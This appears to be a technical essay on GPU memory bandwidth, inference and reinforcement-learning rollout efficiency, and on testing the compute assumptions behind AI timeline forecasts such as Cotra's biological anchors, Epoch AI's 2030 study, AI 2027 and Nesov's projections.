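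*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that batching raised an audio-language model's speed on one H100 from 53 to 5,695 tokens per second, and its utilisation from 0.096% to 9.95%. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a case in which decoding for 64 requests on an H20, a chip NVIDIA made for China, needed about 11 FLOP per byte. The chip can do 74 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so even at 80% of its memory bandwidth it would reach only 12% of its arithmetic peak. The share of memory bandwidth in use is therefore a better measure of how well decoding software works than the share of peak arithmetic.

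### How large a model can be and still respond quickly

The time needed to read a GPU's entire HBM limits the size of a model that has to respond at a given speed. A GB300 takes 36 milliseconds to read its 288 GB at 8 TB/s. Rubin has the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Reading it all would have taken 13 milliseconds at the 22 TB/s first announced, but takes 15 milliseconds at the reduced 19.2 TB/s.

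Suppose the weights fill half the HBM and the caches fill the other half. A model too large for one rack can occupy R racks in a row, each holding some of the layers. If reading all of a GPU's HBM takes time T, a token waits T/2 at each rack for the weights. The racks work on R different groups of requests at any moment, so each rack reads only 1/R of its caches at a time. Over all the racks, that adds up to another T/2. One pass through the model therefore takes at least

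(R + 1) × T/2.

Suppose the target is 80 tokens per second per user and speculative decoding, explained below, produces three tokens per pass. Each pass can then take 37.5 milliseconds, which allows one GB300 rack or four Rubin racks. With 4-bit weights, half of a rack's 20.7 terabytes of memory holds 20.7 trillion parameters.

| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read all HBM | 36 ms | 15 ms (13 ms as first announced) |
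| Racks in a row | 1 | 4 |
| Largest model, total parameters | about 20 trillion | about 83 trillion |

The memory capacities and bandwidths are published specifications. The speed target, the three tokens per pass, the even split of memory and the 4-bit weights are estimates, and the result depends heavily on them. At 40 tokens per second, the ceilings would be 62 trillion parameters for GB300s and 187 trillion for Rubin. If speculative decoding produced only two tokens per pass, Rubin's ceiling at 80 tokens per second would fall to 41 trillion, and a half-full GB300 rack would be too slow to reach that speed. NVFP4's scale factors lower each ceiling by 11%, and 8-bit weights would halve it. Real systems would also be slower, because the calculation leaves out the time spent on arithmetic and on communication between GPUs.

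At 4 bits per parameter, the dense version of the example run's model, with 13 trillion parameters, fits within half of a GB300 rack. The mixture-of-experts version, with 260 trillion, would need 13 racks. By the same formula, the mixture-of-experts version could generate at most 12 tokens per second for each user on GB300s and 29 on Rubin. A developer who could afford to train such a model might still choose a smaller one.

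### Why training depends on generation

Slow generation also slows training. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows training on existing text, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores these attempts (called rollouts), and the optimiser makes successful behaviour more likely. The model changes with every update, so it has to keep generating new rollouts.

Several groups have measured how much of each step goes to generation. *History Rhymes* (2025) covers mathematics and code models, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a complete training run, and *ROSE* (2026) covers tests of models that interact with simulated environments. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier work and reports new measurements.

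| Measurement | Setting | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% for code, 91% for mathematics |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8 billion parameters, dense | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 87% |
| *ROSE* | 8 and 32 billion parameters, simulated environments | Over 70% |
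| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |

The share of time spent generating text rises with the length of the answers. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took up only 23–37% of the model's time in an earlier stage of reinforcement learning that used less compute.

Memory bandwidth is the main limit on generation speed, according to *SortedRL* (2026). Uneven answer lengths make the problem worse because the batch shrinks as answers finish, and the GPUs then read the same weights for fewer tokens. In the simplest design, no update to the model can start until the longest answer is finished. In the tests for *ROSE*, at least three quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30% of the generation time. In one step recorded in *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

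These are shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic is much smaller. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so if the model trains once on every token it generates, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. If that quarter takes 85% of the time on the same GPUs, they calculate 17 times more slowly while generating than while training. Average utilisation is then a fifth of its level during training. If the example run's 2×10^28 FLOP went entirely to reinforcement learning of this kind, it would need 12 million GPUs instead of 2.4 million.

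### How one large run divided its GPUs

Newer systems run generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection did this for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s over four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating text for each one training. Generation therefore used 80–84% of the GPUs, close to its share of time in the simpler systems. If all the GPUs were in full use for the four weeks, their total GPU time would be about 2.2 times that of Beam's pretraining, which ran on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days.

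When training and text generation run at the same time, some answers come from an outdated version of the model. In Reflection's system, an answer in progress continues with the new weights but keeps the cache that the old weights produced. The GPUs recompute the cache at the next turn of the conversation. The largest source of outdated data was that attempts at the same task used different versions of the model.

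The GPUs assigned to generation also process input (prefill), because agents send their growing histories back to the model after each tool call. For much of Beam's run, these GPUs processed more new input tokens than they generated, even though over 94% of the input was already in the cache. Prefill makes much better use of the tensor cores than decoding does, so memory bandwidth does not account for all of these GPUs' time.

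Reflection reports using 21% of the 16-bit peak for pretraining and 7.7% for later training on contexts of 512,000 tokens, but its table has no figure for reinforcement learning. Serving tests suggest how low utilisation may be during reinforcement learning. When eight B300s replayed recorded coding sessions in BF16 at 50 tokens per second per user, each GPU generated 122 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 0.25% of the GPU's BF16 peak, not counting the arithmetic for new input.

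### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses some of the GPU's idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model gives a proposed token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q), so a token with p = 0.3 and q = 0.6 is accepted half the time. At the first rejection, the large model supplies a replacement and the software discards the rest of the draft. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as ordinary decoding with the large model alone.

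Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, write the average time per token as

(T_draft + T_verify)/τ,

where the numerator is the time for drafting and checking, and τ is the average number of tokens gained in each round. Beam's draft model has 1.9 billion parameters and proposes seven tokens at a time. The next table gives its results on four B300s when the large model always chooses the likeliest token.

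| Test | Tokens per round | Speedup, 1 request | Speedup, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The speedup is only about half the number of tokens per round, so a round of drafting and checking takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary step. This is probably partly because eight tokens use more experts than one, so the GPUs must read more weights. The threefold gain used in the ceilings on model size is realistic for mathematics but optimistic for conversation.

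With more users, checking tokens that the model then rejects uses computation that other requests need. Reflection's engineers found that checking 8 positions instead of 16 was faster in 11 of 12 settings, although it produced fewer tokens per round. For conversation with 128 simultaneous requests, the speedup rose from 1.46 to 2.00. DeepSeek's DSpark adjusts how many tokens it checks based on the load and its confidence in each token. Cheng and colleagues found that, with real users, DSpark made DeepSeek-V4-Flash 60–85% faster per user than a system that already drafted one token at a time, at the same total throughput.

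In reinforcement learning, the large model keeps changing, so the draft model can stop matching it. DeepSeek therefore continues to train its draft model alongside the large one and uses it to speed up rollouts, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *EfficientRollout* (2026) also applies speculative decoding to rollouts. Speculative decoding should help most near the end of a step, when only a few long answers are unfinished and most of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity is idle.

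### Smaller caches and sparse attention

Models can also store less for each token of context. Attention heads can share keys and values, several neighbouring tokens can share one compressed entry, and several layers can share one cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines all three and stores the main cache in about 4 bits per number. Its cache takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 1/437 of that of the company's first model. A million tokens take up 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 389 for the first model. (Each layer also keeps a small cache for the most recent tokens, which does not grow with the context.)

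Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the GPU reads at each step. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a small scoring network compares the current token with the compressed entries and selects 512 of them for full attention. Some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the second half of the model, the first layer to make a selection scans the whole context and marks about 16,000 candidate positions, and later layers search only among those. As a result, the arithmetic for one token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. The layers that scan the full context still read more as it grows.

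*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor V3.2, although it has more active parameters.

It is harder to tell how much these methods reduce quality. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash, but it has almost twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from the 4-bit cache.

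### Fewer bits and faster memory

Storing the weights in fewer bits reduces the time spent reading them and leaves more room for caches. Beam's weights take 934 gibibytes in BF16 and about 274 in NVFP4, where only the experts use 4 bits. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and 50 tokens per second for each user, eight B300s generated 4.2 times as much text in NVFP4 as in BF16. The smaller model fit on four GPUs, which raised the gain per GPU to 6.0 times. On the recorded coding sessions, the gain with four GPUs was at least 3.7 times. The NVFP4 model scored 0.45 points lower on average over 22 benchmarks.

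Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such changes. The optimiser uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, and Gholipour and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between the generating and training software can distort the updates without any visible error.

Chips that hold a model's weights in SRAM don't have to read them from HBM. NVIDIA's Rubin platform includes such a chip, the Groq 3 LPU, which has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and 80 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. It can read its entire memory in about 6 microseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds for a Rubin GPU. But a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters would need 3,200 of these chips, compared with six Rubin GPUs. The chips would also have to exchange results at every layer. An all-reduce among eight GPUs on NVLink typically takes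 10 microseconds. If each exchange took that long, a 126-layer model with two exchanges per layer would need 2.5 milliseconds per token for the exchanges alone. Communication between chips would then limit speed more than memory bandwidth.

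## Testing the compute assumptions of a timeline forecast

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability often assume that someone will do a training run of a certain size by a certain year. The calculations for the example run can be repeated for that size to find how many GPUs the run would need, how much it would cost and which limit it would reach first.

### A procedure

1. Find the amount of compute, the year and the length of the run. If the forecast gives no length, three months is a fair default.
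2. Convert the compute into GPUs, power and money. In 90 days, a GB300 at the measured 1,060 TFLOP/s does 8.2×10^21 FLOP, and a complete installation draws 2.12 kilowatts per GPU.
3. Compare the run with the utilisation cliff and the latency wall, which are at about 2×10^28 and 2×10^31 FLOP for three months on H100 servers. Both grow with the square of the run's length.
4. Ask whether the forecast needs one run of this size or many smaller jobs. The two limits apply only when all the GPUs update a single model together.
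5. Check whether the figure is raw compute, meaning the operations that chips carry out, or effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in the forecast's reference year, 10^27 raw FLOP count as 10^28 effective FLOP. Only raw compute needs chips and electricity.

Rental prices from 2024 provide a fixed basis for estimating the cost of a training run. That year, an H100 rented for about $2 an hour. At 40% of its BF16 peak, it does 1.4×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $1.4 trillion. Newer chips cost less per operation, so a later run would cost less than this.

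The table applies the first three steps to four forecasts, with every run squeezed into 90 days on GB300s.

| Forecast | Compute, FLOP | Year | GPUs | Power | Cost at 2024 prices | Compared with the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, one human lifetime | 10^24 | – | 120 | 0.3 MW | $1.4 million | 1/20,000 |
| Cotra, middle estimate with 2020 algorithms | 10^35 | – | 1.2×10^13 | 2.6×10^7 GW | $1.4×10^17 | 5 million times |
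| Epoch AI | 2×10^29 | 2030 | 24 million | 51 GW | $280 billion | 10 times |
| AI 2027 | 10^28 | about 2026 | 1.2 million | 2.6 GW | $14 billion | 1/2 |
| Nesov | 1.3×10^27 | 2026 | 160,000 | 0.3 GW | $1.8 billion | 1/15 |
| Nesov | 2×10^28 | 2028 | 2.4 million | 5.1 GW | $28 billion | equal |
| Nesov | 2.2×10^29 | 2031 | 27 million | 57 GW | $310 billion | 11 times |

The largest training run with a widely used public estimate appears to be the one for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish these figures now, so a larger run may exist. The example run is 40 times as large as Grok 4's. If the compute used in the largest run grew fourfold a year from mid-2025, it would reach that level in early 2028.

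### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra assumed that the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. The lowest estimate, 10^24 FLOP, is the brain's total computation over the billion seconds a young adult has lived. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, counts the activity of every nervous system in the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which are for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. These depend heavily on how long the network must work on a task before it receives feedback on its performance.

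The median of the whole distribution was around 10^35 FLOP, and the median date was about 2050. The 10^35 figure assumes the algorithms of 2020, so a run with better algorithms would need fewer raw operations. The forecast assumed that algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and spending would rise to about 1% of GDP. If algorithms became 100 times as efficient, the run would need 10^33 raw FLOP. That is about 50 times the latency wall with a batch of 4 million tokens, but well below the wall of 5×10^34 that follows if batches grow with the amount of text.

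Power would be a problem long before that. Performing 10^33 FLOP in three months on GB300s would take about 260,000 gigawatts, while Epoch AI puts the installed capacity of the United States at around 1,200 gigawatts. Epoch AI also finds that chips have become 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year. If that trend continued from 2026 to 2050, the same run would need about 700 gigawatts, more than the country produces on average today.

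The fourth step matters most for the evolution anchor. Evolution tested vast numbers of animals in parallel, and a similar computer search could use many separate clusters. The latency wall would limit how fast generations could follow one another but not the total compute, though the search would still be too expensive to run.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median date to about 2040, partly because AI that automates research might be enough to meet the forecast's threshold, and partly because she gave more weight to training with short tasks. Both changes shift the forecast towards smaller training runs, which are the ones that hardware could plausibly carry out.

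### Whether brain estimates convert into GPU arithmetic

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, objects that such estimates treat an operation in the brain as equal to one on a GPU. Neurons fire rarely, and a synapse works only when a signal arrives. Each synapse also stores its own strength where the brain uses it, while a GPU has to fetch its weights from a separate memory.

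Round numbers show how large the mismatch could be. Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses and each receives one signal a second. Counted as multiply-accumulates, that is 2×10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of one H100's 8-bit peak. But a GPU that copied this activity would have three worse options or costs to face:

- If it advanced in steps of a millisecond and multiplied by every synapse at each step, it would do a thousand times as much arithmetic, enough to fill 100 H100s at peak.
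- If it skipped the silent synapses, it would fetch 10^14 bytes a second at one byte per weight, which is the full memory bandwidth of 30 H100s. Scattered reads would make this slower still.
- Either way, the weights would take up 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s.

The estimated requirement is therefore a fraction of one GPU based on the FLOP count, but more than a thousand GPUs based on storage alone. Cannell's objection is sound for anyone who wants to imitate a brain on a GPU or run one brain-sized model for a single user.

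The objection is weaker against forecasts of training. A trained model doesn't need to copy the brain's wiring, sparse firing or way of learning. Engineers choose designs that suit the chip, using dense matrices or activating whole experts, and apply each weight they fetch to thousands of tokens. Cotra used the brain only as a rough guide to how much computation an ability requires, and already assumed that an artificial network would need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s.

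Later results suggest that the middle anchors were too high. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable available. That is at most 100 times Cotra's estimate of the compute in a human lifetime, and at most a billionth of the middle estimate. Better algorithms since 2020 account for some of the difference, and these models may not meet the definition of transformative AI. Still, the brain seems to be a poor guide to training compute in either direction.

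### Epoch AI's run for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the compute used in the largest training run could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when it would reach 2×10^29 FLOP. It concluded that this was likely to be feasible and would require about 6 gigawatts of power. The table above gives 51 gigawatts for the same compute.

The two figures differ because the study expects more efficient computing and longer training runs by 2030. It starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which used a cluster rated at 27 megawatts, and considers a run with 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI divides that 5,000 by 4 for more efficient chips, by 2 for 8-bit arithmetic and by 3 for a longer run, so the new run would need about 200 times Llama's power.

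Some of that progress has already happened. Llama's cluster did about 2.4×10^11 useful FLOP per joule, and the GB300s in the run by Fan and colleagues did 5×10^11. This is a twofold gain, and Epoch AI expects an eightfold gain in total from chips and number formats together. If Rubin also reached 21% of its 8-bit peak, and a rack drew 225 kilowatts, it would do about 1.2×10^12 useful FLOP per joule. A run of 216 days, three times as long as Llama's, would then need about 9 gigawatts before cooling. This is close to the study's estimate, though the gap between link speed and arithmetic speed is wider on Rubin, and its utilisation may be lower.

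The comparison with the cliff also depends on run length. For a 90-day run, 2×10^29 FLOP is ten times the limit for H100 servers. According to the study, a 5-gigawatt campus could complete the run in a little over 300 days. At 300 days the limit rises to about 2.2×10^29 FLOP, so the run would be just about efficient even on the 2024 hardware model, though runs rarely last more than six months.

### AI 2027

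Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The fictional leading company has a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in 2025 and is building data centres that can train one with 10^28.

This forecast is the least demanding on hardware after Nesov's figure for 2026. A run of 10^28 FLOP is below the cliff even for H100 servers. The scenario's compute supplement projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with 15–20% of it at the leading company. At 40% utilisation, 15 million H100s could do 4.6×10^28 FLOP in three months, so the run would take about a fifth of the company's compute over that period. The rest would go to experiments,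 generating training data and running copies of the models. These are many separate jobs, so the latency wall does not apply to their combined compute.

The scenario therefore depends much more on how far AI speeds up AI research than on the size of any training run. At the end of 2025, its authors' new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous one, mainly because they expected smaller speed-ups before that point.

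Evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR, which measures AI capabilities, investigated progress inside Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on real work inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicts.

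Training compute seems to be lower than the scenario assumed. The largest public estimate is half the scenario's figure for 2025, and many of the best models used far less. If Mowshowitz is right about the pace, the forecast has held up so far even though it seems to have assumed too much compute.

### Nesov's path to 2031

Vladimir Nesov, an independent writer on AI hardware, estimates that a leading company will likely have 3–4 gigawatts of power at the end of 2026 and 10 a year later, with about a third or less going to a single pretraining run. Nesov's 2028 run uses 3 gigawatts, compared with 5 in the table, mainly because Nesov assumes that chips reach 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, almost twice what Fan and colleagues measured.

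Compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, a factor of 3.9 per year, but only 11-fold over the next three years, a factor of 2.2 per year.

Training text runs short before GPUs do. Nesov assumes 200 trillion unique tokens and very sparse models, which need more text for each active parameter. The 2028 run would ideally use 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. Nesov makes up the shortfall equally by enlarging the model and repeating the text. The model has 7.9 trillion active parameters, 2.1 times the number that would be best with enough text, and is trained on all the text 2.1 times. A 2031 run would use the text almost four times.

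Nesov has already lowered the forecast. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) responding to Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov guesses that the company's next large run, due to start in January 2027, will use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The earlier forecast for a leading 2027 model was 6×10^27 FLOP in 8-bit. Part of the reduction comes from the number format, since the same chips do half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8 bits. If the 2028 run shrank by the same factor of four, it would use 5×10^27 FLOP, and the example run would come about a year later.

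### Which limit comes first

Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each resource would allow by 2030:

| Limit | What Epoch AI expects by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across the United States | 2–45 GW for one run | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
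| Links between sites | 4–20 petabits per second | 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 |
| Latency | Present network designs | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

Power is the first limit on training and chips are the second, according to the study. Its central estimate of 8 gigawatts for one training run relies on several guesses. It assumes that US data centres grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that uses other than AI take 60 of those. One company then gets a third of the remaining 30 and puts 80% of its share into one run. The estimate would look cautious if Nesov's figure of 10 gigawatts for a single company by the end of 2027 is right. A company could also pay for new gas or solar plants, which Epoch AI thinks would take three to five years and add about 40% to the cost of the GPUs.

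Chip supply depends more on high-bandwidth memory, and on the advanced packaging that joins it to the processors, than on making the processors. The estimates for data have the widest range. The web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and pictures, video and sound might triple the usable total, but nobody knows how much of this is worth training on. A dense run of 2×10^29 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 820 trillion tokens, well above the low end of that range.

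The utilisation cliff is missing from this list. A developer can go past it by paying for more GPUs, but with the loss of utilisation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, training ten times as fast takes 22 to 32 times as many GPUs. Data movement would therefore make the developer's power and chip bill two or three times larger than it would be without that loss. On GB300 racks, with batches that keep growing, even that penalty might not appear until training runs are much larger.

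Spending limits are harder to compare because they depend on what buyers expect to earn. At 2024 rental prices, 2×10^29 FLOP would cost about $280 billion, close to Cotra's spending cap of 1% of annual US output. A run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about 5% of annual output. Cheaper chips would lower both costs, and owning the cluster would spread its cost over several runs. But at 2024 rental prices, a run near the latency wall would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Among the four forecasts, only Cotra's large anchors require runs big enough that latency could limit them, and power and money would stop those runs first.

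### How much progress comes from better algorithms

The fifth step is the hardest because few measurements separate the effect of raw compute from that of algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used in the largest runs would have risen about 4,000-fold over the same period. Some improvements may help large models more than small ones, so the gain at the frontier could be larger.

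Cheaper hardware adds to this for anyone trying to match an existing model. CNAS, a Washington think tank, calculated that better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest sign that the balance has changed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2×10^25 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from its release in 2023 would bring a leading model to 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 2026, but most of that year's Claude models used less than a thirteenth of that. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

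Compute still matters. The word "most" means that the largest Claude models may have used more, and Nesov considers that likely. Kaplan also says that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still use enormous amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, and that the small model's total may leave out the compute used for the large one.

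The size of the largest training run has therefore become a worse measure of progress. A forecast that assumes a certain ability needs 10^28 FLOP could be wrong because the ability arrives with 10^26. In Nesov's example, if one of Anthropic's largest models took 3×10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then reduce the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer could now match it with 10^26, though matching its stronger successors would take more.

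### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Loss is a more direct measure of what pretraining achieves. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

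Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, a steady rise in compute gives smaller and smaller reductions in loss, so the usual growth in compute cannot by itself explain the faster decline.

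It need not have been better algorithms. In the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with both exponents at 0.35 and model and text growing together, the part of the loss above the floor E falls as C^(−0.175). Moving from loss L₁ to L₂ therefore takes

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^5.7

times as much effective compute. 机器之心 lists GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, at 0.761. With a floor of zero, the improvement is worth only 2.7 times the compute. With a floor of 0.4 it is worth 6.7 times, and with 0.6 about 38 times. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, or whether this exponent applies to it.

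Raw compute growing fourfold a year would have risen 32-fold in those two and a half years. Ordinary growth in compute could therefore explain most or all of the improvement over the whole period, but the concentration of so much of it in 2026 still needs explaining.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple answer: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and caught up, using two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused compute. OpenAI's own account is close to this. It credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed to the design of its most recent models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also mentions two possible flaws in the data,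 a change in how the models split text into tokens and the small amount of code in the test.

Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same pretraining loss, but on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scores only 137. The sudden fall in loss in 2026 also did not bring an equally sudden rise in the index. A sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss therefore does not justify shortening a timeline sevenfold.

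Anthropic's acceleration is harder to attribute to extra compute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But dprkay thinks progress for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times its old pace than to twice, and that the jump in quality with the larger Mythos models makes the trend hard to read. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have made the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If this explanation is right, progress may not keep accelerating as it would if AI were improving itself.

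### What a slowdown in compute would do

Google DeepMind's experience in 2026 suggests a larger role for compute. According to Decrypt, the company reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But a month later, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains.

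If compute still drives progress, a forecast should not extend today's trend past the point where compute growth slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the length of task that AI can complete. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute because researchers need it for experiments. They derive that the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute, since both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than under a simple extension of the trend.

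On a logarithmic scale, growth of 2.2 times a year is 59% of growth of 3.9 times a year. Under the same rule, an advance that used to take one year would therefore take about 1.7 years on Nesov's path after 2028. A one-time gain would not change this for long. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning moved the trend forward by less than a year, and would stop helping once reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining.

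The seven-year delay in Whitfill and colleagues' model depends on the assumption that there is no feedback loop in which AI improves its own software fast enough to make up for scarce compute. *AI 2027* rejects this assumption. If such a loop has started, as METR's findings at Anthropic may indicate, slower growth in chips and power would delay progress by much less.
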